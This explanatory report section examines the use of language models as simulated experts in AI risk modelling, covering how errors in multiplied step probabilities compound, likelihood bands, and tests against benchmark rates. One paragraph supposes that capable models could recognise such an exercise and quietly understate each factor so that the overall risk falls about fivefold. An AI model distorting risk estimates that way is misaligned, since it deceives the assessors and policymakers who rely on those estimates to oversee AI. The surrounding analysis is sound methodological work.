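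The error in the product depends on the number of steps as well as the error in each. If the model overestimates each step by the same factor of 1.5, the product is 3.4 times too high with three steps and 58 times too high with ten. The estimated probability of a five-step scenario relative to a three-step one is therefore 2.25 times too high. If the model underestimates each step by a factor of 1.5, this relative probability is too low by the same factor of 2.25. This resembles the earlier case in which splitting only misuse reversed its order with loss of control, except that here the error multiplies.

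Adding steps also has benefits, because a narrower question is easier to answer and shows where a precaution would help. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues recommend splitting a step until an expert can estimate each part. They warn that a detailed breakdown limits the analyst to particular routes and misses others that an expert would have included in a broader judgement.

Steps can also depend on each other. Suppose half of all attackers have the skill for both of two steps and the other half for neither. Each step has a 50% probability of success, and so does the pair, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 25%. The project therefore asks for the probability of each step given success at the previous one. In this example the second answer should be 100%, which gives the correct product. This works only if the estimator properly accounts for the earlier success, and Potash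 found that models' conditional estimates are often inconsistent with their direct ones. The risk model also omits some dependencies between factors. For example, it treats the number of attackers and the probability of success as unrelated, though more people would presumably attempt an attack that is more likely to work.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post about the method, guessed that asking cybersecurity experts directly for the outcome of interest would work better than asking about single steps. Potash's results for language models do not clearly favour either approach. Asking for the total as well as the steps adds only one question and allows the same consistency check as in his test.

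### Correctly ranked steps, wrongly ranked scenarios

A correct ranking of the steps doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of the scenarios, so using only the order of the estimates may not avoid these problems.

| | First step | Second step | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario X, true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Scenario Y, true | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Scenario X, reported | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Scenario Y, reported | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 |

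The model estimates a probability of 0.2 as 0.4 and one of 0.9 as 0.95, and gets 0.5 right. Its estimates put every step in the correct order, but it still ranks scenario Y above scenario X when X is more likely.

Ranking the steps by likelihood shows which scenario is likelier only if the steps can be paired so that one scenario's step is at least as likely as the other's in every pair. For example, a scenario with steps of 0.9 and 0.5 is likelier than one with steps of 0.5 and 0.2, and the same would be true of any probabilities ranked in that order. The steps of X and Y cannot be paired this way because Y has both the most likely and the least likely step. Comparing X and Y therefore requires ratios. X is likelier because 0.5 is 2.5 times 0.2, while 0.9 is only 1.8 times 0.5. Asking the model only which step is likelier does not reveal these ratios, which is a practical reason to ask the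 ratio questions recommended in the first section. The analyst can also ask the model to compare the whole scenarios.

Some conclusions hold even when the estimated probabilities have large errors. Within one chain, a precaution that halves the probability of any step halves the total, whatever the other probabilities are. An analyst can therefore compare two precautions knowing only the factor by which each reduces its own step. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about whole risk models in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts. Two models can produce very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same intervention best and the same one worst out of three.

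A ranking of precautions does not help someone decide whether an AI system's total risk is below a limit. Jackson and colleagues argue that this decision may call for conservative assumptions and upper bounds. A model that covers only selected scenarios tends to give a lower bound on total risk.

### Likelihood levels

A likelihood level is a band of probabilities, typically covering a factor of ten. It is more precise than a ranking but less precise than an exact probability. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) use such bands in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which applies a method from nuclear and aerospace engineering to AI. As Murray and colleagues describe it in the methodology paper, an assessor gives a scenario a likelihood level with defined odds and a severity level from marginal to globally catastrophic, then uses a table to combine the two into one of ten risk levels.

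Suppose one level runs from 0.01% to 0.1% and the next from 0.1% to 1%. A model only has to compare the probability of loss of control (c) with a few reference probabilities to place it, which is much easier than choosing between 0.04% and 0.05%. The levels would also distinguish a total of 0.1% from one of 40%, which a ranking of the five risks alone would not.

Grouping probabilities into levels distorts them most near the boundaries. With a boundary at 0.1%, risks of 0.09% and 0.11% receive different levels despite being nearly equal, and 0.11% shares a level with 0.9%, which is about eight times higher. If a model's estimates vary between 0.08% and 0.12%, its level will change from run to run. Recording both levels is more informative than recording only the more frequent one.

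The level of a combined risk also can't always be worked out from the levels of its parts. Five mutually exclusive risks of 0.03% each all belong to the lower level, but their total of 0.15% belongs to the higher one. If each risk were 0.015%, the individual levels would be the same, but the total of 0.075% would stay in the lower level.

Multiplying probabilities that are known only as levels compounds the uncertainty. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. If an assessor knew only that each lay between 1% and 10%, the product could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Using the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, about 3.2%, could make the product wrong by a factor of up to 32 in either direction. It is therefore safer to calculate with numbers and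 ranges and convert only the final result into a level.

### The case for and against simulated experts

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were divided about simulated experts. The main argument for using them is that few people understand both AI systems and a field such as cybersecurity, and structured elicitation takes a lot of those people's time. The shortage is severe. The project's researchers approached 43 experts to get nine, for only one of nine scenarios. Some participants could imagine well-calibrated general forecasters making up part of the shortage, but others doubted they would know enough about the technical steps.

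Unlike a human panel, a simulated panel can also repeat the whole exercise with one piece of evidence removed, so researchers can find out what an estimate depends on.

However, Jackson and colleagues say that the absolute accuracy of these estimates has yet to be shown. They credit Quarks and colleagues with showing that simulated experts can give internally coherent and directionally plausible estimates. Human estimates are also an uncertain standard for comparison, because expert groups diverge widely. Jackson and colleagues also review work that found models biased towards well-represented subjects and inconsistent with one another. Policymakers may also trust a panel of people more, even where a simulated panel forecasts just as well.

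The most distinctive objection is that the method is circular, because the tool that estimates the risk is the same kind of system as the source of the risk. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems could recognise such an exercise and give distorted answers. If a model lowered each of ten multiplied factors by 15%, their product would fall to about a fifth of its original value, yet each estimate would be no further from the true value than Claude's probabilities sometimes were from the human experts'. Nobody has reported that a model did this, and ordinary caution would produce the same pattern.

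Using models from several developers would make a shared distortion less likely, and it need not reduce accuracy much. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests on cybersecurity benchmarks, the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Jackson and colleagues favour combining simulated experts with human oversight. For the cyber risk model, the scarce human experts could concentrate on the quantities, where the human and simulated panels differed most.

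### Known rates as a test of accuracy

Lorenz and Fritz tested estimates from a panel of five personas against published success rates for various AI agents on the tasks in three security benchmarks. They withheld one rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining rates and descriptions of the agents and tasks. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points.

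Removing the names and descriptions lowered the correlation on two of the benchmarks to −0.22 and −0.40, so these panels were not just continuing a pattern in the numbers. The panels' stated ranges were less reliable than their estimates and contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases.

The estimates were therefore in nearly the right order and numerically close, but the events were not rare. An average error of five percentage points is modest for a rate of 40%. For a step with a true probability of 1%, an error of that size could give an estimate of 6%, which would inflate the estimated probability of the whole chain sixfold. The benchmarks also measure what AI agents do in a test, which is easier to observe than what attackers achieve with the agents' help.

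Developers can count some rare events because they happen inside a computer. For example, they can send an AI system the same harmful request a million times and record how often it complies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied behaviours that may not appear at all in a test of ordinary size, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. For each query in a small sample, they estimated the probability that it produces the behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They extended this trend to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries, for instance from a thousand to a million.

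These forecasts come from a statistical trend, so they don't show whether a language model can judge such rates when asked. Parulekar and Liu likewise tested statistical methods when they graded estimates of small probabilities against counts. No published study appears to have scored models' own likelihood judgements against counted rates of rare behaviours.

Such a study would be fairly simple. An experimenter could measure the rates of ten behaviours, ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and ask a different model which behaviour in each pair is more common. In separate conversations, the model would estimate each rate as a number. The comparisons would test whether it ranks the behaviours correctly, and the estimates would test how close it gets to the measured rates, ideally using a scoring rule suited to small probabilities. Measuring the rates would take the most work, since distinguishing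 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 by three standard errors takes about 540,000 runs of each behaviour. The rates would also have to be new, or the model might know them from its training.

A good score would not carry over directly to the five risks. Whether a cyber attack (b) kills 1,000 people depends on attackers, defenders and chance, and nobody can rerun those a million times. But the rate at which an AI system complies with a harmful request could be one factor in the chain. Jackson and colleagues recommend checking parts of a risk model against experiments like this, such as trials that measure how much an AI system helps novices. Experts, whether human or simulated, then don't have to guess the factors that experiments can supply.
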